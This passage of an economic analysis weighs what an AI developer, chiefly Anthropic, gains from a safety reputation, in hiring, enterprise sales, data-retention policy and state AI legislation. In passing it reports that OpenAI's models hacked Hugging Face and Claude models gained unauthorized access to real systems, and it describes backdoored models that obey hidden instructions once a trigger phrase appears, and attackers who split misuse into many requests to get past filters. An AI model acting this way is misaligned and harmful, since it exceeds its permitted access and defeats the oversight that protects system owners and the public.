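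This is hard to reconcile with Hedblom and colleagues' finding that people worked faster, especially as John List worked on both studies. One possible explanation is that short online tasks gave people more opportunity to cheat and less reason to care about keeping the job. The risk for an AI developer is that employees might feel they did their part by joining the careful company, and then take less care over a tedious safety test. Nobody has shown this, but the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz describes a similar attitude at Anthropic in his newsletter, thezvi. He says the company works hard at its safety culture, and that this shows in conversations with its technical staff, but that many there now expect to "muddle through" because they are better at operations than their rivals.

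### Who stays, and why

The best-known retention figures come from SignalFire, a venture capital firm. It reported in 2025 that 80% of Anthropic's recruits were still there after two years, compared with 78% at Google DeepMind, 67% at OpenAI and 64% at Meta. It also reported that engineers were eight times as likely to leave OpenAI for Anthropic as to go the other way, and nearly 11 times as likely in the case of Google DeepMind.

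The retention figures fit the idea that safety branding keeps staff, but only loosely. Google DeepMind comes within two percentage points of Anthropic, although its public image depends much less on safety. The ratios look more striking, but they also depend on company size and growth. If employees at two companies were equally willing to switch, a company with three times as many employees would lose about three people to its rival for every one it gained, and the gap would widen if the rival were hiring quickly. Half of xAI's 12 founders had left by February 2026, and its branding has emphasized safety less than Anthropic's. However, founders are not typical employees, and they could have left for many reasons other than safety.

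Meta's attempt to hire away leading researchers with enormous offers in the summer of 2025 was closer to an experiment. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that some offers included signing bonuses of $100 million, and that none of OpenAI's best people had accepted. Within weeks, several OpenAI researchers left for Meta. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that many of his employees had turned Meta down and that he would not raise individual salaries to match its offers. Both men had an obvious interest in saying that their staff would not leave for money. Anthropic does seem to have lost fewer people than OpenAI, as one would expect if its employees valued its mission highly.

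It is also what one would expect if they thought their shares would soon be worth much more. Anthropic's draft prospectus of October 2026, which describes the company to investors before it sells shares to the public, gives a sense of the possible gains. According to a close reading in thezvi, the company recorded a loss of more than $80 billion for the first half of 2026, of which $72 billion was an accounting charge that arose mainly because its stock had gained value. Employees with unvested shares, which they would forfeit by leaving early, would have had a strong reason to stay during such a rise, whatever they thought about safety.

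Good models also attract staff, since researchers like to work on the best system. The third quarter of 2026 could help separate this effect from that of the mission. thezvi describes the quarter as a rough patch in which users disliked several of Anthropic's models and the company's growth slowed, while its stated mission stayed the same. If staff became much more likely to leave in those months, model quality had probably been part of what kept them.

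The appeal of colleagues is harder to separate from the appeal of the mission. Someone who joins Anthropic today purely to work with excellent researchers may still be responding indirectly to its safety reputation, if that reputation attracted those researchers. Jaan Tallinn, who invested early in Anthropic and also funds AI safety work, thinks it plausible that being able to point to "aligned" investors helped with initial recruiting, though he says this is unclear to him. He is more confident that the company could have raised the money elsewhere. If both views are right, his investment may have mattered more as a signal to the first recruits than as money.

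In thezvi's reading of the prospectus, Anthropic claims a grand purpose while trying to sound like a normal company, mentions existential risk only briefly, and plays down its willingness to make real sacrifices for safety. It also tells investors that it will lose to its rivals unless it achieves recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do more and more of the work of building their successors. A recruit who joined to slow the AI race could find this discouraging.

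Its share structure is more encouraging to recruits. Employees hold special shares that carry votes on certain matters but no claim on profits. They hold these almost entirely in proportion to the ordinary shares they have pledged to charity. The pledges are decent evidence that these employees want more than wealth, but they may still care about the share price, because a higher price increases what their charities receive.

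### A hypothetical discount of 10%

None of these studies gives the pay discount an AI developer gets for its safety reputation, but a hypothetical discount can show how much money might be at stake. thezvi, citing the prospectus, reports about 5,300 employees and revenue of $35 billion in the year to September 30, 2026. If these employees would cost an average of $500,000 a year each at a company without a safety reputation, and they accept 10% less to work at Anthropic, then Anthropic saves $50,000 per person, or about $265 million a year.

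The discount is less than 1% of revenue. It is also small compared with profit. Anthropic's adjusted operating margin in the third quarter was reportedly 11% on revenue of $16.8 billion, which is an adjusted operating profit of about $1.85 billion. A quarter's share of the discount would be $66 million, or less than 4% of that profit. If average pay were $1 million, the discount would still be only about 1.5% of annual revenue.

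The saving looks much larger next to the cost of safety work. At the discounted pay of $450,000, $265 million would employ about 590 people. Lower wages would therefore cover roughly the full cost of a safety department that size, excluding computing. An outsider impressed by the department's size would need to know how much of it was funded by lower pay for other staff.

A safety reputation may benefit a company more through the researchers it attracts than through the lower pay they accept. If a few researchers joined because of the company's reputation and their work raised revenue by 1%, the company would bring in another $350 million, more than the entire pay discount. Pay data would not show this benefit, and might even hide it if the company paid those researchers generously.

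### What employees find out

Hiring differs from other sources of private return because the people who accept lower pay because of a company's safety reputation then work there. They can see whether the safety team gets the computing power it asks for and whether managers postpone a launch after a bad test, and they can leave if they find that the safety program has no substance.

With the same hypothetical saving of $50,000 a year, a recruit who stays at a sincere developer for four years saves it $200,000. A recruit who joins an insincere developer, discovers the truth after ten months and leaves saves it only about $42,000. If replacing that recruit costs $100,000, the insincere developer loses about $58,000 by hiring them. Claims aimed at recruits could then distinguish the sincere developer from the insincere one, even if the same claims made to customers could not.

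OpenAI's *superalignment* team is the best-known case of employees learning what outsiders could not. In July 2023 OpenAI announced the team, which would work on controlling AI systems much smarter than people, and invited researchers to apply. It promised to give the team, over four years, 20% of the computing power the company had secured by then. Access to computing power is a large part of a job's appeal in this field, so the promise was effectively part of the job offer.

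In May 2024 the team's two leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, resigned, and OpenAI dissolved the team. Leike wrote that the team had been struggling for computing power and that safety had taken a back seat to products. *Fortune* then reported, citing people familiar with the team, that the team had never received anything close to the promised share and that OpenAI's leadership had repeatedly turned down its requests. Leike joined Anthropic later that month. An outsider could hardly have proved a breach with more than three years of the promised four left, but the people whose requests had been refused could already judge whether OpenAI was keeping its promise.

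Three public resignations in 2026 also provided evidence about the employer, different in each case. In February Mrinank Sharma, who led research on safeguards at Anthropic, wrote in his farewell letter that he had repeatedly seen how hard it was to let values govern actions. He said this of himself and of society as well as of the company, so it counts only mildly against Anthropic. In September Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, quit with a warning that AI could kill all humans. thezvi calls him the most famous of those who have left in protest. NDTV reported that he left before his equity had vested, which makes his departure a costly signal and strong evidence that he meant what he said. But someone with his fears might resign from any frontier developer, whether or not that developer was sincere about safety.

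David Robinson's resignation from OpenAI is unusually informative about the company because nobody expected him to object and a colleague who stayed endorsed the core of his criticism. Robinson had worked there for three and a half years, led the drafting of its current safety framework, and overseen the safety reports on 12 major launches. In the essay quoted at length by thezvi, he argues that AI companies need the safety culture of a nuclear power plant or a busy airport, and says that as far as he knows he never met a colleague at OpenAI with experience of making aircraft or reactors safe. Others at OpenAI could contradict this claim about hiring, but Joshua Achiam, who works there, called the core of the critique "substantial and correct". He also described Robinson as someone who had not arrived with fixed opinions about existential risk.

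The same post reports that OpenAI felt forced to fire three of its safety researchers that week. Dismissals are harder to interpret because they are the employer's choice rather than the employees'.

Several resignations in a row may also be weaker evidence than they seem. thezvi describes Coxon's departure as the tipping point of a *preference cascade*, in which people who had kept doubts private speak up once they see others doing so. The later resignations may then reflect old doubts that had become easier to express, rather than new misconduct.

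Before a cascade starts, employees' silence can also mislead outsiders. Suppose 20 employees know that a safety program is empty, and each independently has a 5% chance of saying so publicly in a given year. The chance that nobody speaks is about 36%. If valuable shares and loyalty to colleagues lower each person's chance to 1%, the chance that nobody speaks rises to about 82%, so outsiders can infer very little from a quiet year.

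Contracts can also make former employees less likely to criticize a developer publicly. Until May 2024, OpenAI asked departing employees to sign agreements not to criticize it, and those who refused risked losing their vested equity. Anthropic also had non-disparagement clauses in some of its severance agreements and began removing them that year.

Some employees try to protect themselves against these pressures in advance. One person who joined Anthropic in 2021 has said publicly that he wrote down what would make him leave, including a severe or willful violation of the Responsible Scaling Policy, and that he would not treat his pay or pledged donations as a reason to stay or keep quiet. In 2026 Anthropic removed the policy's promise to pause, and a critic then asked him why the change did not count as a violation. His commitment has a weakness, because a company that can rewrite its policy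 through the proper procedure can drop a promise without violating the policy.

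## Company customers: buying reliability and buying restraint

A company that buys access to an AI model can test the product, but it learns much less about the developer than an employee does. Developers sell both reliability and restraint as "safety," and how much a safety reputation earns from these customers depends on what they think they are buying.

*Reliability* means that a model makes few errors, keeps the customer's data secure and resists misuse. The buyer gets most of the benefit. A bank will pay for a chatbot that misquotes fewer interest rates, as it would for any useful feature, because it will have fewer complaints to settle. *Restraint* means that a developer delays, limits or withholds a model because it could be dangerous. This benefits everyone the model might have harmed, most of whom are not customers, while customers may have to wait longer or work under tighter rules.

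Anthropic disclosed an example of restraint in its October 2026 prospectus. The company delayed training a new model for more than a month while it improved its defenses against theft, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic IPO filing reveals month-long AI training pause and security failures* (2026). The company warned investors that such pauses could delay revenue and leave it behind its competitors.

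A developer's reputation for restraint can still earn it money from a buyer who wants only reliability. Suppose a bank would pay an extra $500,000 a year for the more reliable of two models, and nothing for a promise to pause dangerous projects. Rare errors are hard to measure before signing, so the bank may treat the promise as a clue to reliability. If it thinks the developer that made the promise has a 60% chance of offering the more reliable model, and the other developer 40%, the 20-point difference makes the promising developer's model worth $100,000 a year more to the bank.

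The bank may be right to infer reliability from the developer's promise of restraint, because careful habits could produce both. But after a year of use, the bank has its own error records and learns little more from the promise. If the developer then drops the promise, the bank has hardly any reason to leave, so revenue from customers like this gives the developer little incentive to keep its word.

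Outsiders can mistake strong sales of a reliable product for proof that the market rewards restraint. A legislator who believed this might see less need for a law requiring restraint.

### How Anthropic makes the case

Anthropic wrote *Your partner in safer, more responsible AI*, a sales sheet for corporate buyers, when Claude 3.5 Sonnet was its latest model. Much of the sheet presents research on dangerous behavior as research on business risk. For example, Anthropic had shown that a model can behave normally until a particular phrase appears and then follow hidden instructions, and the sheet links this to data breaches and sabotage inside a company. Anthropic then promises buyers "fewer PR crises, less downtime, and lower chances of regulatory fines."

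In the sheet, Anthropic presented the Responsible Scaling Policy as a source of ethical guidelines for the buyer's own AI strategy but left out the policy's promise to pause, which was the part most likely to inconvenience a buyer.

The customers quoted in the sheet mostly praise reliability. GitLab, which makes software for programmers, liked Claude's accurate code and its ability to limit "distracting, unsafe, or deceptive behaviors." The delivery company DoorDash valued Claude's resistance to made-up answers and malicious instructions. The best evidence that reputation itself mattered comes from nCino, which sells software to banks. Its head of data and AI recalled that one of his team's first questions was about each supplier's trust and security policy, and that Anthropic seemed ahead. The model's performance also impressed him. Because a seller chooses its own testimonials, these show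 what some buyers valued but are little evidence of how common such buyers were.

On its company page, *Making AI systems you can rely on*, Anthropic calls building "reliable, trustworthy, and secure systems" a collective responsibility and adds that "the market agrees." It then immediately discusses the "race to the top" on safety, so a reader could easily conclude that customers are also willing to pay for restraint.

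Dario Amodei has made the same case for years. CIO Dive reported that in 2024 he told an audience in Washington that Anthropic focused on making models safe, secure and reliable, and saw no conflict between that and having the best model. In a mid-2025 *Economist* article, reprinted by Mint, he said the company had avoided entertainment products because they might be addictive and had concentrated on work instead, a choice he called "synergistic" with the safety mission. According to Semafor's *Anthropic reportedly preparing for IPO* (2025), by December 2025 he was arguing that companies want models they can easily control and understand, and that the world needs such models to avoid disaster.

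This is plausible where reliability and restraint overlap. A method for detecting when a model deceives its users would help both a bank and the public. But customers want a model they can control, and restraint sometimes means the developer keeps that control. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026. *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security, Data Retention*, by the research firm Forrester, explained that questions about cybersecurity, biology or chemistry could trigger a block that sent the user to an older model. Anthropic said this happened in under 5% of sessions. A drug company would presumably run into the block more often than an advertising agency.

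### What the spending figures show

Companies buy a great deal from Anthropic. Menlo Ventures, a venture capital firm, surveyed 495 American decision-makers in November 2025. AllMind's *Anthropic IPO Preview* reports that the survey put Anthropic's share of corporate spending on language models at 40% and its share of the coding market at 54%. Menlo has invested in Anthropic and profits if other investors think well of it, so the figures need support from elsewhere. Some support comes from Ramp, which provides corporate cards and sees what its clients pay for. In April 2026 Anthropic passed OpenAI in business customers for the first time in Ramp's data, according to Axios' *Anthropic faces AI spending backlash before IPO* (2026), though Ramp's clients are not a random sample of companies.

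Market shares show how customers divided their spending among developers, but not why. Customers might have chosen a developer for its safety, coding ability, or price, or because a cloud provider recommended it.

The spending figures in the prospectus are a better clue. *What Anthropic's IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues, existential risks* (The Indian Express, 2026) reports that for every $100 that customers had spent on Claude a year earlier, the same group was now spending about $900, even counting those who had cut back or left. They probably found far more work for the models, since their opinion of Anthropic's character is unlikely to have improved that much in a year.

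A safety reputation could still have mattered at the start by helping Claude pass a customer's security review, in which case the later growth in that customer's spending would be partly due to it. If only 2% of Anthropic's $35 billion in annual revenue came from customers who would otherwise have gone elsewhere, that would be $700 million, more than twice the hypothetical pay discount of $265 million. Revenue is not profit, so the two are only roughly comparable. A return of that size would be very hard to detect in market shares.

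Coding ability probably explains more of the sales. In 2025 Claude 4 was already popular with coding start-ups such as Cursor, and Anthropic hoped programmers would introduce it to the rest of their companies. Anthropic had built Claude Code, its programming tool, for its own staff and sold it only as an afterthought. But coding may not explain all of the sales. If coding made up half of all spending and Menlo measured both shares the same way, Anthropic would have had 26% of the rest.

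Price matters as well. Axios reported that companies were resisting the cost of AI, and quoted a chief executive who called the risk of customers switching to cheaper models "existential." This suggests that few buyers feel loyal to a supplier because of its principles.

Early in 2026, Anthropic dropped its promise to pause, and soon afterwards it overtook OpenAI in Ramp's data. Customers evidently did not leave in large numbers over the promise. But this is a poor test of what customers will pay for restraint, because Anthropic's models were improving at the time and its dispute with the Pentagon had brought a surge of consumers, which may have hidden some buyers' objections.

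The other event was a poor test of a prediction by Ravi Mhatre of Lightspeed Venture Partners, a large investor in Anthropic. He told *The Economist* in 2025 that Anthropic's safety focus would pay off once models went "off the rails." In July 2026 OpenAI's models hacked Hugging Face, but thezvi thinks Anthropic struggled relative to OpenAI in the following quarter. Mhatre may still be right, because Anthropic admitted, also in July, that Claude models had gained unauthorized access to real computer systems, and its models were unpopular that quarter anyway.

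A proper comparison would have to hold the model constant. Researchers could offer real purchasing managers the same model at the same price and randomly vary whether the description covers error rates and data protection, the developer's readiness to withhold dangerous models, both, or neither. The offer would have to lead to an actual contract, as Burbano's job advertisements led to jobs, because people easily overstate their principles in a survey. The offer would also have to mention that restraint might delay the buyer's next upgrade.

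If about half of the managers accepted the offer, such an experiment would need roughly 1,570 managers per description to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of five percentage points. Splitting Menlo's 495 respondents into two groups would give the same chance only if the difference were about 13 points. A cheaper method would use cloud platforms such as Amazon Bedrock, where customers can choose among several developers' models. Researchers could check whether customers leave a developer when its reputation changes but its models do not.

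### Thirty days of stored prompts

In June 2026 Anthropic imposed a safety measure that many customers disliked, which gives outsiders better evidence of restraint than the spending figures do. It required prompts and answers to be stored for 30 days for Fable 5 and for Mythos 5, a version of the same underlying model that has fewer safeguards and is offered only to approved partners. The requirement overrode some corporate customers' agreements for *zero data retention*, under which the developer does not store their prompts or the model's answers.

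Anthropic's reason, given in *Data retention practices for Covered Models*, was that some attacks become visible only across many requests. An attacker might send hundreds of slightly different versions of a forbidden question and hope that one gets through. If each version has a 1% chance of passing the filter, 300 independent attempts have a 95% chance of at least one success. A filter that discards each request after checking it cannot detect the pattern. Espionage and extortion campaigns pose a similar problem because an attacker can split them into tasks that each look innocent.

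OpenAI agreed with this diagnosis while competing for the same customers, so Anthropic is unlikely to have invented it as a pretext. In Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026), OpenAI's head of product policy, Aleah Houze, gives the example of somebody who asks about weaknesses in a company's software in one conversation, then asks about remote access or what security tools can detect in a later one.

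Anthropic promised not to train models on the stored data, allowed employees to read it only in restricted circumstances, such as after an automated warning, and logged every reading in a record that reviewers could not alter. The security chiefs of Databricks and Stripe endorsed the retention requirement in statements preserved in Hacker News' *Anthropic requires 30 day data retention for Fable and Mythos*.

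Many other customers objected, especially those in regulated industries. *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* (Willing, 2026) describes complaints that the policy made it hard to use the best models with sensitive information. Anthropic later explained the difficulties in *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers*. A company that lets a new supplier hold its data has to notify its own customers and change contracts. Laws and professional rules may also restrict who can read privileged legal papers or drug-safety reports, so an Anthropic employee could not simply review a suspicious conversation.

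In a risk report published in August, the company had predicted that the policy would be unpopular and would "pose real risks to our business success," especially if competitors did not follow. OpenAI did not follow, and within about a week it previewed a system that would send OpenAI a narrow warning signal about possible misuse without showing it the customer's prompts.

Anthropic discussed the retention problem again in its prospectus, as thezvi points out. He mentions it alongside the unpopular models and OpenAI's impressive GPT-6 Astra in his discussion of the third quarter, when Anthropic's revenue grew by "only" 45%. Nobody outside the company can tell how much each contributed to the slowdown.

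This requirement is some evidence of Anthropic's sincerity, because a developer that cared only about pleasing customers would not have introduced it. But a purely self-interested developer might have introduced it too, for fear of the lawsuits and regulation that could follow if criminals used its model in a major cyberattack.

In September Anthropic announced a compromise called Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, designed with more than 100 customers. The data is still kept for 30 days, but the customer can store it in its own cloud account under its own encryption keys. *Anthropic introduces zero data retention option for firms using advanced AI* (Metz) reported the launch of an early version in November. Anthropic's software occasionally scans the stored data for 15 minutes at a time. If it finds something suspicious, the customer gets an alert with the relevant details and decides what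 to do. Anthropic also gets an alert but cannot see the conversation that triggered it.

This preserves much of the original purpose, though probably not all of it. An attacker who spread a campaign across several companies' accounts might do too little in any one of them to set off an alert, and Anthropic could no longer compare their records. The system also relies on customers to investigate their own staff.

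The transition is harder to defend. From September, Anthropic offered eligible customers zero retention on Fable until the new system was ready for them, although it had called retention "essential" only weeks before. According to Anthropic's *Covered Models*, however, the exemption covers customers' own internal business applications, filters still check every request as it arrives, and Anthropic can withdraw the arrangement. Established companies using a model internally may also be less dangerous than the average user. Even so, Anthropic accepted a gap in its monitoring to keep these customers.

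The episode fits a developer that is sincere up to a point. It accepted a commercial risk for about three months, then found a way to get most of the same protection with less commercial risk. Customers resisted monitoring when it required them to give up control of their data, and praised it when they kept that control. Help Net Security's *Anthropic's Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* quotes Wells Fargo's security chief as saying his industry needed the new safeguards. Anthropic had turned an act of restraint into something closer to reliability, which it could sell.

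### Why airlines avoid the word "safe"

Reminding buyers of danger can also put them off the whole product. *What Anthropic's Dario Amodei can learn from the airline industry's painful lesson* (Gioino, 2026) describes how airlines came to this view. The historian Richard Popp found that by the 1930s they followed unwritten rules against advertisements showing mountains, night flights, large bodies of water or maintenance work, because these might make readers think of a crash. Pan Am broke with this custom in the 1980s by advertising its security during a wave of hijackings and bomb threats. In December 1988 a bomb destroyed Pan Am Flight 103 over Lockerbie, Scotland, killing 270 people. According to Glen Winn, an aviation security expert, the disaster convinced the industry to stop using the word "safe" for good.

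Gioino thinks Anthropic is making the same mistake as Pan Am. Anthropic ran a television advertisement that showed a burning house, facial recognition in a crowd and rows of tombstones, while a voice asked whether people could trust AI. Sam Altman said he had thought it was satire. Gioino accepts that engineers, corporate buyers and investors see the company's warnings as diligence, but she suspects the general public hears only that AI is dangerous.

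The comparison with airlines has limits. Passengers can assume that regulators hold every major airline to similar standards, so an airline gains little by claiming to be safer than the rest, but AI buyers can't assume this about developers. A bank's security chief also assesses dangers as part of the job, and is unlikely to be put off by a supplier that mentions them.

Warnings about the dangers of AI may be more profitable for small developers than for large ones. Suppose a warning campaign shrinks a market of 100 by 10% but raises the advertiser's share by five percentage points. A developer that starts with a 30% share would see its sales rise from 30 to 31.5 (35% of 90), while one that starts with 60% would see them fall from 60 to 58.5 (65% of 90). Most of the damage from the smaller market falls on a small developer's rivals, but a market leader bears most of it itself. Warnings about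 AI are therefore better evidence of sincerity when they come from a market leader, which Anthropic is becoming.

Another risk, suggested by Pan Am's experience, is that a company that has advertised its safety may lose more than its rivals after an accident. In the two-type model, this raises *L*, the loss from being found out, and so discourages insincere developers. But Pan Am suffered a terrorist attack, which could also happen to a careful company. If accidents depend mostly on luck, the fear of one deters sincere and insincere developers alike.

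### Who pays for safety along the supply chain

Many companies use AI models to serve their own customers. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models this arrangement with one developer and several competing firms. In its example, travel agencies use a chatbot that might give customers bad legal advice about cancellations. Bad advice hurts the agencies, so they will pay for a safer model.

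The provider first chooses how much safety training to do. It then bargains with each firm over a fee, after which the firms can add safety training of their own and compete for customers. Each firm's cost per unit of output is

*a* + *b* / (*k* + *n*^*ρ*)^*β*

where *n* is the provider's safety training and *k* is the firm's own. The exponent *ρ* lies between 0 and 1, because general training transfers imperfectly to a particular business. *β* measures how quickly training reduces accidents, *b* how much the remaining accidents cost the firm, and *a* the cost that no further training can remove.

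Tsoy finds that competition generally leads the firms to invest more in safety than would maximize the industry's total profit. The provider may invest too little, because it pays the full cost of its training but collects only part of the firms' gains. Suppose there are ten firms, *ρ* is a half, training costs everyone the same, and the firms pay by subscription and still do some training of their own. Total industry profit is then highest at a level of 25, on a scale where the untrained baseline is 1. A provider with enough bargaining power to get half of the gains chooses 6.25. Charging by the amount of text processed would lower this further.

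Minimum safety standards can raise investment in the model, although very strict ones might drive the provider out of the market. A subsidy to the provider could also help.

Tsoy assumes that accidents neither directly damage the provider's reputation nor make it liable. But Anthropic warned in its prospectus that failing to manage safety risks could harm its brand and its results, as NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday* reported. It also warned that people harmed by its models could sue, according to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*. Companies routinely list every risk they can think of in such documents, so the warnings don't show how large the losses would be. Still, Tsoy's assumption looks too strong for a developer whose brand is safety.

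Tsoy reports that making the provider liable leads to similar results. The risk of losing its reputation could still change a particular decision. Suppose some safety training costs the provider $10 million and saves its customers $16 million, of which the provider can recover $8 million in higher fees. It will not do the training. If the training also spares it an expected $3 million in damage to its reputation, its total benefit rises to $11 million and it will do the training. Safety branding may increase that expected damage, which would give even an insincere provider a reason to invest.

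Damage to the whole industry's reputation has a weaker effect. Anthropic also told investors that a serious incident involving any frontier AI could hurt its business, as Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI* reported. A developer that prevents such an incident also protects its rivals, at no expense to them.

The model covers reliability but not restraint, because it deals with everyday errors and leaves out catastrophic risks. Its equations still suggest what would happen to restraint if all the harm fell on people other than the firms and their customers, and those people could not make the firms pay for it. Accidents would cost the firms nothing, so *b* would be zero, the firms would pay nothing for extra safety, and the provider would do no training beyond the baseline. The provider would do more only if it cared about the harm itself,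 or if someone other than the firms could make it pay.

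## Governments: regulatory goodwill, favorable rules and retaliation

A government can make a developer pay for harm to people who never bought its products, through fines, lawsuits or a power to block models. Governments also buy AI systems and decide which rules a developer's rivals must follow. A reputation for safety might therefore earn a developer three kinds of private return:

- *Contracts* to supply government agencies.
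- *Goodwill*, meaning access to officials, lighter scrutiny and a voice in drafting laws.
- *Favorable rules*, which cost the developer less than they cost its rivals.

Government contracts are the easiest of these benefits to measure, and Anthropic earns little from them. It told investors in its prospectus that they bring in less than 1% of its revenue, which would be less than $350 million on annual revenue of $35 billion. The company may have hoped for more. In October 2025, Amodei pointed out that Anthropic was offering Claude to the entire federal government for $1, a price that makes commercial sense only as a way to win goodwill or later sales.

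Goodwill is harder to measure, and developers may get much of it because they are large. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of AI laws by a Washington think tank, attributes the similarity of these laws partly to the few companies that advised lawmakers everywhere, including Meta, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and OpenAI. Meta had this role without a safety brand. The federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which tests models before release, made its first agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI. Anthropic's reputation for caution may have helped it get an agreement earlier, but Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI have since signed their own.

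### Rules that cost rivals more

The economists Steven Salop and David Scheffman explained the third kind of return in *Raising Rivals' Costs* (1983). A company can profit from a measure that raises its own costs if the measure hurts its rivals enough. The rivals then sell less or charge more, so the company can win their customers or raise its own prices. Unlike in a price war, it does not have to sell at a loss, and it gains even if the rivals survive. In their model of a dominant company with many small competitors, the measure is profitable if it raises the price the company can charge by more than its average cost.

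Safety rules can work this way because some of the cost of compliance is fixed. Suppose a law makes every developer spend $8 million a year on testing, audits and reports. That is 0.08% of revenue for a large developer with revenue of $10 billion. For ten small developers, each with revenue of $50 million, it is 16%, and turns each one's $5 million profit into a $3 million loss. If all ten close and the large developer picks up 30% of their combined sales, it gains $150 million in revenue. If it keeps 40 cents of each dollar as profit, it makes an extra $60 million, compared with the $8 million it spends on compliance.

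An exemption for developers with revenue below $500 million reverses this result. The small developers pay nothing and stay in business, so the large developer is $8 million worse off. It could still gain on a rival of its own size if it already did the required testing and the rival did not. But $8 million hardly matters to a company with revenue of $10 billion. To hurt a large rival, a rule would have to delay the rival's products or cut off something it needs.

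Companies that gain from a rule often have allies who want it for better reasons. The economist Bruce Yandle described such alliances in *Bootleggers and Baptists* (1983). Baptists supported laws that closed bars and liquor stores on Sundays because they objected to drinking, and bootleggers supported the same laws because their legal competitors had to close. Politicians could cite the Baptists in public while the bootleggers profited. In AI policy, people who fear a catastrophe resemble the Baptists, and a large developer that wants fewer competitors resembles the bootleggers, though that developer can also employ people who fear a catastrophe.

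Bootleggers profit from Sunday closing laws, but their support is not evidence of whether those laws reduce drinking. Likewise, a developer's profit from a safety law is a reason to doubt that its support comes from concern for safety, but a poor reason to reject the law.

### Sacks's charge and Amodei's reply

On October 14, 2025, David Sacks, then the White House's AI and crypto czar, accused Anthropic of running "a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering." Nextgov's *Anthropic CEO defends support for AI regulations, alignment with Trump policies* (2025) reported that he was replying to Jack Clark, an Anthropic co-founder who had called AI a "real and mysterious creature." *Regulatory capture* usually means that an industry has gotten its regulator to serve the industry's interests. Sacks suspected Anthropic of frightening legislators into passing rules that would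 hold back start-ups.

Amodei answered a week later, pointing out that SB 53, the California law Anthropic had supported, exempts companies with annual revenue below $500 million, and that Anthropic had proposed an early version of that exemption. He added that harming start-ups would make no sense because tens of thousands of them were customers. He also denied that the company was at odds with the administration in general. It had praised the White House's AI Action Plan and opposed only one provision of Trump's 2025 budget bill, a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws, which the Senate removed 99 to 1.

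The exemption is the strongest of these arguments, because a developer that wanted to burden small rivals would be unlikely to have suggested it. The point about customers is weaker, because a rule could be written to burden only the start-ups that train their own models and compete with Anthropic, while sparing those that build on Claude and are its customers.

Albergotti (2025), in *White House feud with Anthropic reveals broader AI safety concerns*, drew on long experience of corporate spin to conclude that Clark and Amodei "aren't faking it." He also quoted the commentator Liron Shapira, who accepts that Anthropic's employees are worried but thinks the company benefits from presenting the problem as one it can solve, which makes it seem acceptable for anyone to build AI. Shapira's criticism is compatible with sincerity. Sacks's charge need not depend on insincerity either, since a company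 that supports regulation out of real concern for safety can still profit from it.

### Who supported which state laws

The state laws offer a better test than the argument between the two men. CSIS compared four that matter here:

| Bill | Outcome | Whom it covers | Outside evaluation |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 1047 | Vetoed, September 2024 | Models trained with over 10²⁶ operations at a cost of at least $100 million, and some fine-tuned versions | Required |
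| California SB 53 | Signed, September 2025 | Models above 10²⁶ operations from developers with revenue of at least $500 million | Optional, but developers must disclose whether they used it |
| New York RAISE Act | Signed, December 2025 | Same as SB 53 | Same as SB 53 |
| Illinois SB 315 | Approved by mid-2026 | Frontier developers and their evaluators | Required |

Anthropic did not back SB 1047 as first written. In July 2024 it asked for changes, including removing the state's proposed power to punish poor safety practices before any harm had occurred. Legislators accepted many of the changes, and in August the company told Governor Gavin Newsom that the bill's benefits likely outweighed its costs. OpenAI, Google and Meta objected to the bill, while Elon Musk, the owner of xAI, supported it. A company trying to raise its rivals' costs would have had little reason to soften the bill, but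 one might have expected a company mainly concerned with safety to endorse it without reservations.

Anthropic endorsed SB 53 in September 2025. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic supports California's AI law*, the company would have preferred a federal law but did not want to wait for one. A month earlier, OpenAI had asked Newsom to treat developers as compliant with state rules if they had already signed up to comparable federal or European ones. This would have lowered the cost of complying with SB 53 for OpenAI and every other large developer.

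Anthropic's record on the RAISE Act is less flattering. In June 2025 Clark criticized the bill as too broad and said its fines could endanger smaller companies, although the bill targeted large developers. Before the governor signed it, a political committee partly funded by OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, announced a campaign against its sponsor, the New York legislator Alex Bores. Anthropic and OpenAI both welcomed the act after she signed a milder version.

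Earlier versions of SB 53 and the RAISE Act required outside evaluation. Both bills lost the requirement, which CSIS connects with industry opposition. Illinois kept the requirement, which suggests that industry opposition was not always decisive. Amodei has since said that Anthropic argued for a stronger SB 53 than the one that passed, but outsiders would need the lobbying letters and drafts to check this.

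The final laws require large developers to publish a safety framework, assess risks and report serious incidents, but CSIS found that major companies had already adopted many of these measures voluntarily. The laws therefore probably did little to raise OpenAI's or Google's costs relative to Anthropic's. They also spared small developers, so raising rivals' costs is a poor explanation for Anthropic's support.

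Self-interest is a more plausible explanation for some of Anthropic's other positions. The company wants the United States to keep advanced chips and chipmaking equipment out of China, where they would help its competitors. Amodei has also called for a crackdown on distillation, which means training one developer's model on the outputs of another's, and for mandatory testing of all sufficiently capable models, including *open-weight* ones, which anyone can download and run. Capital Brief reported that he made these proposals while denying that he wanted to ban open-weight models. Testing could still burden developers of open-weight models more than others, because they can't withdraw a model or monitor its users after release.

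But self-interest alone does not predict who supports such rules. OpenAI would gain about as much as Anthropic from stricter chip controls, yet thezvi says it is backing away from them. Amodei says the policy has caused trouble with industry partners on whom Anthropic depends. He also says Anthropic refuses to sell its services to companies controlled from China, which immediately reduces its revenue. Rivals that still sell there can take those customers.

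### The leaked federal bill

In October 2026 Anthropic faced nearly the opposite accusation. Politico obtained a draft federal AI bill that the company had been showing to members of Congress, and safety advocates complained that the bill was too weak.

The draft would require frontier developers to publish safety plans, report serious incidents and hire independent evaluators. It is based on Anthropic's June 2026 framework, which would cover developers of very large models whose yearly AI revenue exceeds $500 million or whose yearly AI research budget exceeds $1 billion, according to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026). Unlike SB 53, the spending test would cover a well-funded rival that had little to sell yet.

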